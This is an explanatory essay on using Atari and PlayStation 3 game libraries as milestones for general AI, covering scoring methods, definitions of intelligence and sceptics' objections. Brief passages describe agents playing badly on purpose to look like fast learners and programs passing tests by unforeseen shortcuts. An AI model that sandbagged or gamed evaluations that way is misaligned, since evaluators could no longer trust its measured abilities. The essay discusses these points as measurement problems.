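# Atari and PlayStation 3 games as milestones on the way to general AI, and the dates they imply

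## The Atari, PlayStation 3 and Grand Theft Auto V milestones

Researchers have measured progress in artificial intelligence with games since the early checkers programs, and later used chess and Go. A chess program plays only chess, and in the 2010s interest moved to collections of video games, where a single method has to handle shooters, mazes and tennis. That work led to an informal series of milestones for general AI (often shortened to AGI), meaning an AI that can learn and do about the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. The lowest milestone is the library of the Atari 2600, meaning all the games released for that 1977 home console. The higher milestones are the library of the PlayStation 3, which Sony launched in 2006, and one famous game from that library, Grand Theft Auto V.

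Some people think that an AI that reached the last milestone would have shown human-level general intelligence. Others don't claim this, but use the dates of the milestones to estimate when general AI will arrive. Sceptics answer that skill at games is weak evidence of general intelligence. All three groups need to know what the milestones require, but the milestones are worded more loosely than the confident tone of the debate suggests.

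### What each milestone demands

The Atari milestone comes from *The Arcade Learning Environment*, a 2013 paper in which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues released software that connects AI programs to Atari 2600 games and reports their scores. They proposed the goal of general competency across the whole range of Atari games, meaning that one method could play any game without being tailored to it. They thought this was achievable fairly soon but would require new breakthroughs.

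*Atari early*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter wording. The AI must outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge. AI Impacts put the question to machine-learning researchers in a 2016 survey. The word "all" matters because publishers released over 500 games for the console, while most results cover only Atari-57, a fixed set of 57. MIT Technology Review reported that DeepMind's Agent57 had learned "all 57 Atari video games" in the collection, which is about a ninth of the library.

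The PlayStation 3 milestone is the same test on a console three decades newer. The AI must learn to play any given game from its library about as well as a person does.

The Grand Theft Auto V milestone requires the AI to play a single game instead of a library, and adds a limit on information. The game is a crime story set in a large simulated city, where the player drives, shoots, flies and follows missions. The AI must play from pixels only, which means that it receives the screen image and sends controller inputs but has no access to the game's internal data. A program with that access can read the position of every car as a number, without having to see the car. KentuckyFC made the same distinction in *Neural Net Learns Breakout By Watching It On Screen, Then Beats Humans*, a December 2013 notice on the technology site Slashdot, writing that computers had played well with direct access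 to the program and badly when they had to look at a monitor.

Bellemare and colleagues gave one of their Atari learning programs all 128 bytes of the console's working memory, but it did no better than the programs that worked from the screen. They suspected that the image carries structure that is hard to extract from the raw bits.

Neither of the two later milestones has an agreed pass mark. "Playing Grand Theft Auto V" could mean crossing town without a crash, finishing one mission or completing the story. Only completing the story looks like a plausible test of general intelligence.

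### Why these three, and who proposed them

The dates largely explain the choice. The article by Bellemare and colleagues came out in June 2013. Grand Theft Auto V went on sale that September for the PlayStation 3 and Xbox 360. In December the London company DeepMind released its first Atari paper, about a neural network (a program of many simple connected units, which learns by adjusting the strength of the connections) that played several of the old games from the screen image. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, extended the method to 49 games in February 2015. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to raise a reward such as the game score.

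So anyone following the news in those two years had two reference points close together: the games that AI had just begun to play and the most talked-about game that people were playing. The PlayStation 3 library was also convenient because its list of modern games was nearly complete once Sony released the next console in November 2013, much as the Atari list was complete.

Bellemare and colleagues had already suggested that once AI had mastered Atari games, researchers could move to the Commodore 64, then to the Nintendo, and so on up to current consoles, with each one a step toward competence in the real world. Sony's current console in June 2013 was the PlayStation 3. Roadmaps of this kind were familiar. Adams, Arel and colleagues had laid out one for reaching human-level general AI, with seven scenarios as milestones.

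The PlayStation 3 and Grand Theft Auto V versions circulated informally, and neither has a clear first author. They fit the online discussion of 2015, when Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, took the Atari result as evidence that simple learning algorithms lead to general AI. *Towards an agent to beat Skyrim*, a personal essay by jmacc93, proposes a goal similar to the Grand Theft Auto V version. An AI must finish Skyrim, another huge open-world game of the PlayStation 3 era, without privileged information or any earlier exposure to data from the game. Another variant isn't tied to a console. The AI gets random titles from a large and varied catalogue, such as the PC store Steam, and has to do about as well as a casual player on a first attempt.

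### What the two consoles ask of a player

| | Atari 2600 | PlayStation 3, with Grand Theft Auto V as the example |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 160 × 210 pixels, 128 colours | Typically 1280 × 720 pixels, full colour |
| Controls | One joystick and one button, 18 possible actions | Two analogue sticks and more than a dozen buttons |
| Length of play | Minutes | Some 30 hours for the main story |
| Score | Usually a running score | No running score in the story |
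| Language | Almost none | Spoken dialogue, subtitles, written instructions |
| Games in the library | Over 500 | Hundreds at least |

A PlayStation 3 game has about 27 times as many pixels on screen as an Atari game, but this is probably the least of the difficulties. Mnih and colleagues shrank each Atari image to 84 × 84 grey pixels before feeding it to their network, and lost little important information. Shrinking a modern game's images in the same way would make its subtitles illegible.

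An Atari joystick has three positions on each axis and a button that is either up or down, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that a program examining every possible second of play, at 60 images a second, would face 18 to the power of 60 sequences, roughly a 1 followed by 75 zeros. Even if each stick on a modern controller had only nine positions and only ten buttons counted, there would be 9 × 9 × 1,024 combinations, or about 83,000 choices at each moment. Most of these do nothing useful and people ignore them, but an AI has to learn which ones to ignore.

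In the Atari experiments, a single game ran for five minutes at most, and the score gave the program continual feedback. The thirty-hour story of Grand Theft Auto V is as long as 360 such games and has no running score. It has money, and missions that succeed or fail, so a researcher training a program on it must first decide what to reward. Even on the Atari, programs struggled where rewards were rare. Bellemare and colleagues singled out Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that seemed to need planning far beyond their methods.

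Grand Theft Auto V differs in kind from the Atari games because it requires players to understand language. Mnih and colleagues switched off the Atari games' sound for both their program and their human tester, and neither needed it. In Grand Theft Auto V, players learn what to do next from conversations, phone calls and text. An AI playing from pixels alone would have no soundtrack, so it would have to read the subtitles and act on them.

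The Atari program of 2015 also received information besides the pixels. It was given the score as a separate number, and during training the emulator (the software that imitates the old console) also supplied the number of lives remaining. A person reads both off the screen. The strict form of the Grand Theft Auto V milestone therefore requires a program to play a harder game without the help that the Atari program had.

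### The human-normalized score

Atari games count points on unrelated scales, so nobody can compare a raw score in one with a raw score in another. The usual remedy is the human-normalized score, which sets random button-pressing at 0% and a human reference player at 100%:

human-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out a wall of bricks. In the results of Mnih and colleagues, random play scored 1.7, the human tester 31.8 and the agent (the AI program that plays the game) 401.2. The agent scored 399.5 points above random play and the human 30.1, so the agent's normalized score is about 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 0, the same as random play, so its normalized score is 0%.

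The agent never scored a point in one of the two games, yet its average across both is about 664%. A reader who saw only that average would conclude that the agent plays more than six times as well as a person.

Bellemare and colleagues had encountered the same problem two years earlier, with a somewhat different way of normalizing scores. One of their five learning methods looked far better than the rest on average, but its whole lead came from one game, the space shooter Zaxxon. They recommended using the median, which is the score of the middle game when the games are ranked by score, or better still the full spread of scores. The median is resistant to extreme results, but an agent could score zero on 28 of 57 games and still have a median above 100%. Whether an agent meets a milestone for "every game in the library" depends on its worst game, which neither the average nor the median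 shows.

The 100% mark also depends on who the human was. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never used an Atari, with scores averaged over five games. On Seaquest, a submarine game, the beginner scored 156 and random play scored 108, while the best of the simple learning programs scored 665. By the formula, that 2013 program reached about 1,160% of human performance. Mnih and colleagues used a professional games tester with around two hours of practice on each game. Their own agent was a much better learner overall, but it scored below the tester on Seaquest.

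It is also unclear how good the professionals were, and AI Impacts doubts that they were top-level players. In the 2015 results, "human level" meant at least 75% of the tester's score, which the agent reached in 29 of the 49 games. Bellemare and colleagues had a more basic worry about any comparison with humans, because people often play without trying to maximize the score and bring knowledge of the world that is hard to give to a program.

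### Frames as playing time

Papers on Atari report training time in frames, the still images that make up the video. The console shows 60 frames a second, so an hour of play is 216,000 frames and a five-minute game is 18,000. A common training budget of 200 million frames equals about 39 days of continuous play.

Frame counts in Atari research can refer to the frames the agent sees or the frames the console shows. Mnih and colleagues trained for 50 million frames on each game and described this as around 38 days of experience, although 50 million frames at 60 a second is under ten days. Their agent saw only one frame in four and repeated its last action during the other three, so the console showed 200 million frames. A reader who compares two papers without checking which kind of frame they count can be wrong by a factor of four.

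The network's 38 days of practice are more than 450 times the tester's two hours. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. At that rate, emulating 38 days of play takes about nine hours, and the rest of the time goes to the network's own computing. A PlayStation 3 runs its games at the speed at which people play them, so 39 days of practice take 39 days on one machine, and finishing sooner requires many machines running at once.

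### Three meanings of "can play"

The Popular Science headline *Google's New AI Plays Atari Games As Well As You Can* was a fair description of the scores in 2015, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the AI approaches a game as a person does. "Can play" has at least three meanings here, and the milestones differ greatly depending on which one is used.

In the weakest sense, the AI has trained on that very game at length. The 2015 agent could play only in this sense. Mnih and colleagues used the same design and settings throughout but trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, so the network that learned Breakout had no training on Pong.

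Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, which they called "unseen". These games were unseen only in that the methods' settings had not been tuned on them. The programs practised each one for 5,000 rounds before the test, which is as much as 17 days of play at up to five minutes a round. Testing on other games was still worthwhile, because one method did reasonably well on the five tuning games and much worse on the rest. But this kind of test only measures how well a method learns a new game with practice. It doesn't measure whether a program trained on one game can play another.

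A stronger sense requires the AI to train on other games and then play this one with little or no practice, so that any skill it shows must come from what it learned elsewhere. For a console library, this might mean training on 400 games and being tested on another 100. Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in general AI, wrote in *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI* that even this could make a system look more capable than it is. The new games might still belong to a domain that people had already tuned the system for, and he wanted to see it handle entirely new domains.

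In the strongest sense, the AI has never practised the game, and its training data contained no footage, guide or description of it. This is a held-out game, and jmacc93 sets this condition for Skyrim. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, which summarises a paper by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, reports that the famous victories came from systems finely tuned to a single game, and that games a system has never seen remain hard for present systems.

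The Atari milestone, as originally framed, requires only the weakest sense, since it lets the program learn each game from scratch. The PlayStation 3 and Grand Theft Auto V milestones don't specify which sense they require, so two people could agree on everything a system did and still disagree about whether it had passed. The strongest sense may already be impractical to test with Grand Theft Auto V, because the internet is full of walkthroughs and recorded play, and an AI trained on a broad sweep of the web will almost certainly have seen some of them. A clean test of the strongest sense would need a game that hasn't been published yet.

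## The case that playing a whole console library shows general intelligence

Most people who would accept a console library as a test of general intelligence define intelligence as doing well in many different situations. Under that definition, a test needs many different situations, and a console library has hundreds ready-made. The definition is older than DeepMind's Atari results and has a mathematical form.

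### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published the formula in 2007. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, put the idea behind it in one line: intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

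- π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence score.
- μ is an environment, meaning a world with rules for what happens after each action and rules for what earns a reward. Breakout is an environment, and so is chess against a fixed opponent.
- E is the set of environments that count. In the full version it contains every environment that a computer could run.
- V(μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
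- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 11 has a weight of 1/2,048. The weights have to be unequal because E contains infinitely many environments, and a finite total can't be divided equally among them.

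Under this formula, a generalist can outscore a specialist. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and rewards between 0 and 1. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that is perfect in the most complex environment and earns nothing in the others scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A generalist that earns half the available reward in every environment scores about 0.20. A chess program is like the specialist, so people who accept this definition don't consider chess programs very intelligent.

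Schaul and colleagues defend giving simple environments the most weight, which looks odd because these presumably need the least intelligence. They argue that complex environments far outnumber simple ones, so the complex ones still count for a lot together. They also think that a general agent should manage simple things, and they would question the general intelligence of a maths genius who can't tie his shoes.

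Nobody can compute the score. To find K(μ), a researcher would have to check every program shorter than the best description found so far, in case one of them produces the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all the ones that do (the halting problem). The researcher may therefore have a short description of Breakout but never be able to rule out a shorter one. The score also doesn't depend on how long an agent takes to act, so two agents that make the same choices get the same score even if one of them needs a century for each move.

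### Games in place of all environments

Schaul and colleagues wanted a version that somebody could run. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

where l(μ) is the length of some description of the environment, not necessarily the shortest, and τ(μ) is the expected computing time for one round. Anyone can calculate or estimate both. With logarithms to base 2, an environment that takes twice as long to run gains one bit and loses half its weight.

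They estimated the infinite sum by sampling. The tester draws environments at random, with simple ones more likely to come up, lets the agent play each one and averages the results. The average needs no further weighting because the draw already favors simple environments. Ten games give a rough estimate, and a thousand give a better one.

The agent also gets a fixed amount of time for each game, which it divides between learning and evaluation. It decides when to switch to evaluation and can't switch back, and only its average result after the switch counts. Without this rule, an agent could look like a fast learner by playing badly on purpose at the start. Averaging also keeps what Schaul and colleagues call "hyperactive" agents, which act very fast at random, from scoring well just by playing more rounds.

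Finally, they restricted the environments to games written in a game description language, a compact notation that a program can turn into something playable. They gave many reasons for choosing games. A game usually has a score, so nobody has to invent a reward. Designers make games that beginners can start on and experts can still improve at, so weak and strong agents both get a meaningful result. Many games run much faster than real time, and "arguably, there exist games related to virtually every human cognitive task". They thought robotics, theorem proving and conversation each fell short on several of these points.

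Schaul and colleagues answer the objection that most games drawn at random from such a language would be junk. They argue that junk games hardly affect how agents rank. Every agent fails the impossible games and every minimally competent agent passes the trivial ones, so the ranking depends on the interesting games.

A console library is a cruder version of this test. Publishers chose its games because they expected them to sell, whereas Schaul and colleagues would draw games at random. An agent that fails one game in a hundred usually loses little on their weighted average, but it misses the library milestone, which, read strictly, requires success at every game.

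### A substitute for the Turing test

In the Turing test, a program passes if people who converse with it can't tell that it isn't human. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*, proposed replacing it with video games because they thought the conversational test had failed as a research tool. Winning programs relied on prepared conversational tricks. The test also gave no partial credit, because a program either had all the parts of human intelligence or failed badly. Each attempt needed human judges, so nobody could train a program on thousands of attempts.

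The program would have to efficiently complete a varied set of video games that nobody had announced in advance. It would receive only the picture and sound a human player gets, and act only through a simulated version of the same controller. The organisers could also slow its reactions to human speed. They would not give it the rules or a copy of the game in which to test moves before making them. It would have to learn on its own what the game is about and which sights and sounds indicate progress. Apart from the sound, these limits are close to those of the Grand Theft Auto V milestone.

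Lehman and Miikkulainen also suggested a pass mark, which the PlayStation 3 milestone lacks. The organisers rank the program among human players on each game, and it counts as human-level if its average rank beats that of half the people who played the same set. Using ranks removes the distortion that Breakout caused in the Atari averages, because a huge win counts no more than a narrow one. But averaging ranks can still mask total failures. Ranked with 100 people, a program that came first in half the games and last in the other half would average 51st out of 101, which is on the borderline.

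The test would be hard to fake because a programmer can't hand-code solutions to games she can't identify. The organisers draw the games at random from a large stock that includes text adventures, puzzles and 3D role-playing games. Lehman and Miikkulainen thought it would be "challenging (if not impossible)" to find simple strategies that cover the whole range.

This is a judgement about what programmers will fail to invent, and such judgements have been wrong before. Lehman and Miikkulainen themselves note that people once believed human-level chess would require human-level AI, until brute-force search achieved it. They propose to keep adjusting the competition, and to put its purpose above its rules whenever a program finds a way around them. That is sensible for an annual contest, but it doesn't work for a fixed milestone. If the goal is to play the PlayStation 3 library and a program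 does so by an unforeseen shortcut, the people who set the goal have to accept the result or change the goal.

They also proposed starting with easier sets, such as games for young children, and giving programs the score directly at first. The Atari library fits into this scheme as an early step, so passing it would be progress toward human-level AI but wouldn't demonstrate it.

### Why many games beat one

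Togelius (2016) calls his chapter *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* "equal parts propaganda and science fiction", but his complaint about testing AI on single games comes from helping to run competitions on them. The programs got better every year, mostly because their makers understood the game better. In the car racing contest, the early leaders trained a neural network to keep the car on the track. Most later leaders wrote the steering by hand and used learning only to memorise the shape of the track, which was good engineering but revealed almost nothing about intelligence.

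He takes Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the goal, roughly the average performance on all possible problems, and treats a large and varied set of video games as a practical approximation. Super Mario Bros. alone calls for quick reactions, route planning and predictions of how enemies will move. StarCraft, a war game, adds hidden information; Skyrim adds a story to follow; and Civilization, in which the player guides a people through history, requires planning very far ahead.

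Togelius's views only partly support using an actual console's library, though. He calls the Arcade Learning Environment an excellent benchmark but objects that the list of Atari games is finite and public. Researchers can train on each game and tune the whole system to suit the games they know it will face. The PlayStation 3 list is longer but just as public.

Togelius preferred the General Video Game Playing Competition, which he helped to design. Entrants sent in a program, and the organisers ran it on ten games that no outsider had seen, written in a simple language for arcade-style games. Entrants could practise on about 60 other games. The test games became practice games after each round, so the organisers constantly needed new test games, and Togelius hoped that software would eventually generate them.

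Lehman and Miikkulainen also objected that that competition gave programs an exact formal description of each game, which let them simulate it perfectly. The Atari test appropriately limited programs to what was on the screen, but its games were familiar. A convincing library test would have to combine that screen-only input with the competition's use of unfamiliar games kept secret from entrants.

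Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the argument in *AI GAMESTORE*. They would test AI on all the games that people could design and other people could enjoy, which they call the Multiverse of Human Games, and compare it with human players who had the same amount of time and experience. They would weight each game by how likely people are to create and spread it. They deliberately depart from Legg and Hutter, whose weights depend only on description length and so fall mostly on games that nobody would build or want to play.

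They trust human games because they see games as small models of life. Animals learn through play, and people have built strategy, social manoeuvring and movement through physical space into games and handed them down for thousands of years. They call the result "a distilled, concentrated library of the essential skills" for getting around in the human world. Someone who could excel at all these games would have those skills.

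The weakest part of this argument is the idea that people design games to prepare themselves for life. Commercial studios make games they hope people will buy, and a game can be popular because it is soothing or hard to put down. But the argument can work without any claim about purpose, because games exercise a wide range of skills whatever their makers intended.

Ying and colleagues rebuilt 100 popular phone and PC games as short browser versions instead of using a console library, because of copyright, incompatible hardware and the risk that the original games were in a model's training data. The models they tested scored below a tenth of the human average on most of the games. They admit that the set covers only casual games. They favoured games that a person can play reasonably well within a few minutes and without much specialist knowledge, which excludes most of what makes a PlayStation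 3 game hard.

### The library argument, premise by premise

Put together, these writers' reasons make a short argument:

1. People design games for other people, so a game demands abilities that people have.
2. A large library contains many kinds of game, so it samples many of those abilities.
3. No special trick works for all the games.
4. A program that plays them all must therefore be using general ability.

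Studios design games for people. They test each game on players repeatedly and change whatever confuses them, so the finished game fits human habits very closely. A program that lacks those habits might fail even if it is clever in other ways, so we would learn more from a pass than from a failure.

The claim about sampling depends on which library one means. No console game requires the player to write a legal brief or referee a physics paper, and a general AI should be able to do both. Lehman and Miikkulainen's collection could cover some of this, because they would allow trivia games, educational games and even computerised intelligence tests. A console library contains only what publishers released, so its defenders have to add that a program able to play every game would probably have the other skills as well. That is a reasonable guess about a person, since people who do well at one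 kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Whether it holds for a program is disputed, and the AI researcher François Chollet objects that enough practice can produce skill at a game without any general ability.

The case rests mostly on the claim that no trick works for every game. Suppose that 95% of games have a shortcut that lets a program play well without general ability, and that the shortcut for one game is no help with any other. The chance that every game in Atari-57 has a shortcut is then 0.95 to the power of 57, or about 5%. For a library of 500 games, it is about 7 in a trillion. On these assumptions, playing a whole large library well is close to proof of general ability, even though nearly every game in it is worthless as a test on its own. The argument could fail if either assumption is wrong.

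But shortcuts do carry over from game to game. DeepMind's 2015 design reached its "human level" mark on 29 Atari games with a single set of settings. If one method works on many games, those games are closer to a single test than to dozens, and adding more of the same kind barely changes the odds. The strength of the test depends on how many really different demands the library makes. A defender can reply that a method able to learn hundreds of unlike games is no longer a trick and deserves to be called general. The two sides then need to agree on how much practice the method may have on each game.

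### What the PlayStation 3 library adds

On this count of different demands, the PlayStation 3 library is much better than the Atari library, for four reasons.

Language is the clearest example of an ability that PlayStation 3 games test and Atari games barely test. Schaul and colleagues noted that language understanding makes a poor benchmark by itself because it has no natural reward, so somebody has to judge whether the program understood. A game with written instructions removes the need for a judge. If a character tells the player to meet him at the docks and the player drives to the airport, the mission fails.

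A player often has to guess what other characters are trying to do. The opponent in Atari's Pong only has to return the ball, but in a modern game an ally may be lying or a guard may be searching for the player. Online opponents are people trying to outguess each other. Schaul and colleagues observed that when other players are present, an agent usually has to model them and predict what they will do. Lehman and Miikkulainen pointed to the scripted social encounters of 3D role-playing games. Those encounters are a weak test of social skill, because the player mostly picks from a few prepared replies.

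Players have to remember more in a 3D game than in the many Atari games that fit the whole playing field on one screen. The camera in a 3D game shows only a small part of the world at a time, so the player has to keep track of things that are out of view, such as a locked door two corridors back. Schaul and colleagues made the general point that an agent can simply react to a game if it sees the entire state, but has to remember things and form hypotheses about the rest if it sees little.

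Finally, PlayStation 3 games add the need for long-term planning. A player may have to save money or ammunition for something that happens hours later, and an early mistake may not show until then. An agent that improves by linking actions to the rewards that soon follow them learns little from such delayed consequences.

These demands also occur together, which may matter more than any one of them. To finish a mission in Grand Theft Auto V, the player reads an instruction, works out where to go, drives there through traffic and deals with people who try to stop them. A program with a separate shortcut for each demand would still have to decide which one to use at each moment.

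The larger console isn't a better test in every way. Its library has many shooters, sports titles and sequels, so counting games exaggerates the variety. Its games are also slower and more expensive to test on, so it loses two of the advantages that attracted Schaul and colleagues to games. Togelius's objection also still applies, because the list of games is public.

### Cannell's claim about the Atari agent

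Jacob Cannell thought an AI didn't have to play PlayStation 3 games to count as an early step toward general intelligence. In July 2015, he called DeepMind's Atari agent the "most successful early precursor AGI we have" during a long dispute in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that collected the best arguments against worrying about AI.

The library argument relies on the number of games, but he was more impressed by how little the designers had built into the agent. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a machine that starts with a simple learning procedure, a source of reward and almost no knowledge. What it becomes depends on its data. Speech data turn it into a speech recogniser, and Atari turns it into "a little gamer agent". He believed that the human brain is a machine of this type. If so, the Atari agent is also one, but much smaller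 and with much narrower experience. He compared the difference to that between a mouse's brain and a person's.

DeepMind's description of the agent gives this some support. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) point out that a person playing Breakout already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall. They asked how an agent could learn the game without such knowledge, from only the pixels, the control paddle and the score.

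One of Cannell's opponents replied that the agent had no memory. This was nearly literally true, because the network chose each action from only the last four images, which span about a quarter of a second of play, and could not use anything it had seen earlier. This hardly matters in most Atari games, but it would be crippling in a game with a thirty-hour story. The same opponent noted that DeepMind was already working on a network with a separate memory store, and predicted that progress would come from specialised parts like that one rather than from larger networks and longer training. Cannell answered that a neural network with a memory attached is still a neural network. That was a dispute about terminology, but the two also disagreed about where progress would come from.

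Another commenter found the label "far fetched". Researchers had used neural networks for reinforcement learning since TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, and in the commenter's view DeepMind had a bigger network and a more glamorous task. Cannell pointed to the variety of tasks the agent could learn, many at above human level, with only a few million simulated neurons. His argument is stronger, up to a point, because TD-Gammon played backgammon while DeepMind's design worked on dozens of games. But each network trained with that design could play only one game, so "precursor" suits the learning method much better than any of the agents it produced.

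In the comments under Cannell's essay, a critic argued that an agent which needs days of continuous play learns much more slowly than a person. Cannell called that speed superhuman because the agent starts with nothing, while people come to Atari with years of training in seeing and moving. He added that Atari's designers made the games for people with that training.

Events of the past decade have supported Cannell's general outlook more than his example. The opponent who raised the memory problem also held that Watson, IBM's question-answering system built from many special-purpose parts, would beat any single deep network with the same computing power. Large neural networks have since become the dominant approach to language processing, as one would expect from Cannell's view. But they learned mostly from text and little from playing games.

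## The case that game mastery shows little about general intelligence

Sceptics make two separate claims about game milestones. The first is that mastering games is not sufficient for general intelligence. An AI that mastered the PlayStation 3 library but could do nothing else would support this claim. The second is that mastering games is not necessary, so an AI could become generally intelligent, or get most of the way there, while still playing badly. This claim would be supported by an AI that did the work of an office full of professionals but couldn't finish a platform game.

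### How practice buys skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the fullest case for the first claim, with chess as its main precedent. In 1973 the psychologist and computing pioneer Allen Newell listed what chess involves in people: search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a program would need these abilities too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, and its makers found that they had learned little beyond how to build a chess program. Chollet argues that people can use general abilities to learn chess, but a program can play it without any of them.

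We can safely infer intelligence from skill in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using an ability that also applies to other tasks. A program's developers can instead build in their own knowledge of the task, in which case the skill reflects their intelligence, not the program's, or they can give the program enormous amounts of practice. Chollet argues that either method lets them produce as much skill as they like at a task they know about in advance.

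Chollet's extreme example is a program with a lookup table that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies the action. With enough entries it would play Breakout very well, and Chollet thinks it could "solve" any video game for which unlimited training data can be generated. More entries would make it a better player but wouldn't help it with a situation unlike any in the table. He thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way, although he allowed that later ones might do better.

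Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into new skills. Suppose two agents start with the same knowledge and reach the same score in a new game, one after two hours and the other after 38 days. By his definition, the first is more intelligent. He concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is the task of learning many different new tasks.

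One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Someone who cares mainly about what an AI can do might go further and argue that if a system had practised every task that people do, it wouldn't matter how long the practice took.

A program can often practise a game cheaply and endlessly, which makes games one of the easiest places to gain skill through practice. Practice on that scale is rarely available elsewhere. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million recorded driving situations were too few to teach a network to drive by ordinary training on examples. Most work also includes situations that nobody planned for.

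### The 58th game

The argument for using a console library assumed that hundreds of games were unlikely to all have their own shortcuts. Chollet objects that practice is a single shortcut that works on every game an AI can practise enough. Adding games requires more training but not a different kind of ability. He applies this objection to the Arcade Learning Environment and other collections of tests. Like Togelius, he argues that developers know the tasks in advance and can train AIs on them, so the collection still measures skills rather than general intelligence.

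A laboratory could train 500 separate networks, one for each game in a library, and add a small program that recognises the title screen and loads the right network. This system would play the whole library and so meet the library milestone as people usually word it, but it would have no network to load for a 501st game.

DeepMind's Atari results roughly fit this pattern. MIT Technology Review pointed out that people often missed that Agent57 had to retrain for each new game, even though its learning algorithm stayed the same. Critics have said the same about MuZero, another DeepMind system, which could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. Its defenders can fairly reply that the method could learn the 58th game, but it would need another long round of practice, and Chollet wants to count the amount of practice.

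He also discusses OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team battle game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat some of the best players in the world. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who weren't champions to find ways to beat it reliably.

### When the game gets easier

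An agent's skill may not even extend to an easier version of the game it trained on. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) by overwriting parts of the Atari's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. This should not affect a player who watches the ball, but earlier research had found that agents judged the ball's height from the opponent's bat, which normally follows the ball.

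Researchers trained several kinds of agent on 17 games for 200 million frames each, then tested them on the originals and about 30 altered versions. Every kind scored significantly lower on the altered versions. About 130 people also practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and one altered version for 15 minutes each. They did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA held up best among the agents that learned directly from pixels, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Agents called SCoBots, which work from a list of the objects on the screen, held up better, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15.

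The comparison somewhat favors people. Blüml and colleagues chose those 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them. People also had 15 minutes to get used to the change, while the agents got no further training. IMPALA's average across the wider set of altered games was above the level of expert human players, so the paper's title looks too strong. Even so, a person who has mastered a game doesn't usually get worse when it gets easier.

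Two 2018 papers reported similar results. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a trained agent's score fell dramatically when researchers filled in one line segment at the start of Amidar, an Atari game about tracing lines. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, other researchers altered a game's picture in ways that shouldn't trouble a person, and a network trained on the original scored at most 3 points on the altered versions.

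### Held-out games and limits on practice

Chollet objects to testing AI on familiar games with unlimited practice, and he proposes a test that avoids both. Developers train an AI on a game, and an independent examiner then produces variants that the developers have never seen. The variants need new rules or new ways of playing, not just new levels. The AI's score depends on how much practice it needs to reach a set standard on each variant, adjusted for how different the variant is. For example, an AI trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends, a rival game of the same type. In a weaker version of the test, it would have to learn new Dota 2 characters, which a strong human player can use well on the first try.

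Such tests need a steady supply of new games, which researchers have begun to produce. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses arcade-style games written in a compact language, so new ones can be added quickly. Ying and colleagues can make a game in about half an hour and keep 90% of their collection private.

Togelius and his co-authors would also limit practice. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that they want an AI to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them and in about the playing time a person needs. NYU Tandon puts that time at perhaps tens of hours. Togelius and his co-authors think AI researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this.

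These repairs answer the first claim, but they replace the original milestone with a harder one. The library would serve only as a source of test games, and the PlayStation 3 library would be a poor source because its games are so well known.

Someone who wants to keep the original wording can instead reply that training separately on every game in a modern library would take an impractical amount of play. At OpenAI Five's rate, 500 games would take 22.5 million years of play, or 22.5 million consoles running at normal speed for a year. That figure is certainly too high, because OpenAI wanted to beat champions and the milestone requires only ordinary human play. But the amount needed might still be large enough to force a laboratory to find a method that carries skills over from one game to the next, and such a method would be evidence of general ability.

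This reply justifies the wording only while practice stays expensive. It also leaves out Chollet's other source of skill, prior knowledge. An AI trained on the web gets human knowledge of famous games from guides and recorded play, and may then need much less practice.

### Tests as stand-ins

Both of the sceptics' claims are examples of the proxy problem in choosing AI milestones. Researchers can't directly measure whether a machine has some ability, so they pick a test that stands in for it. Test scores correlate with the ability in people who haven't prepared specially for the test. Once developers aim at the test, they look for the easiest way to pass, which may not require the ability.

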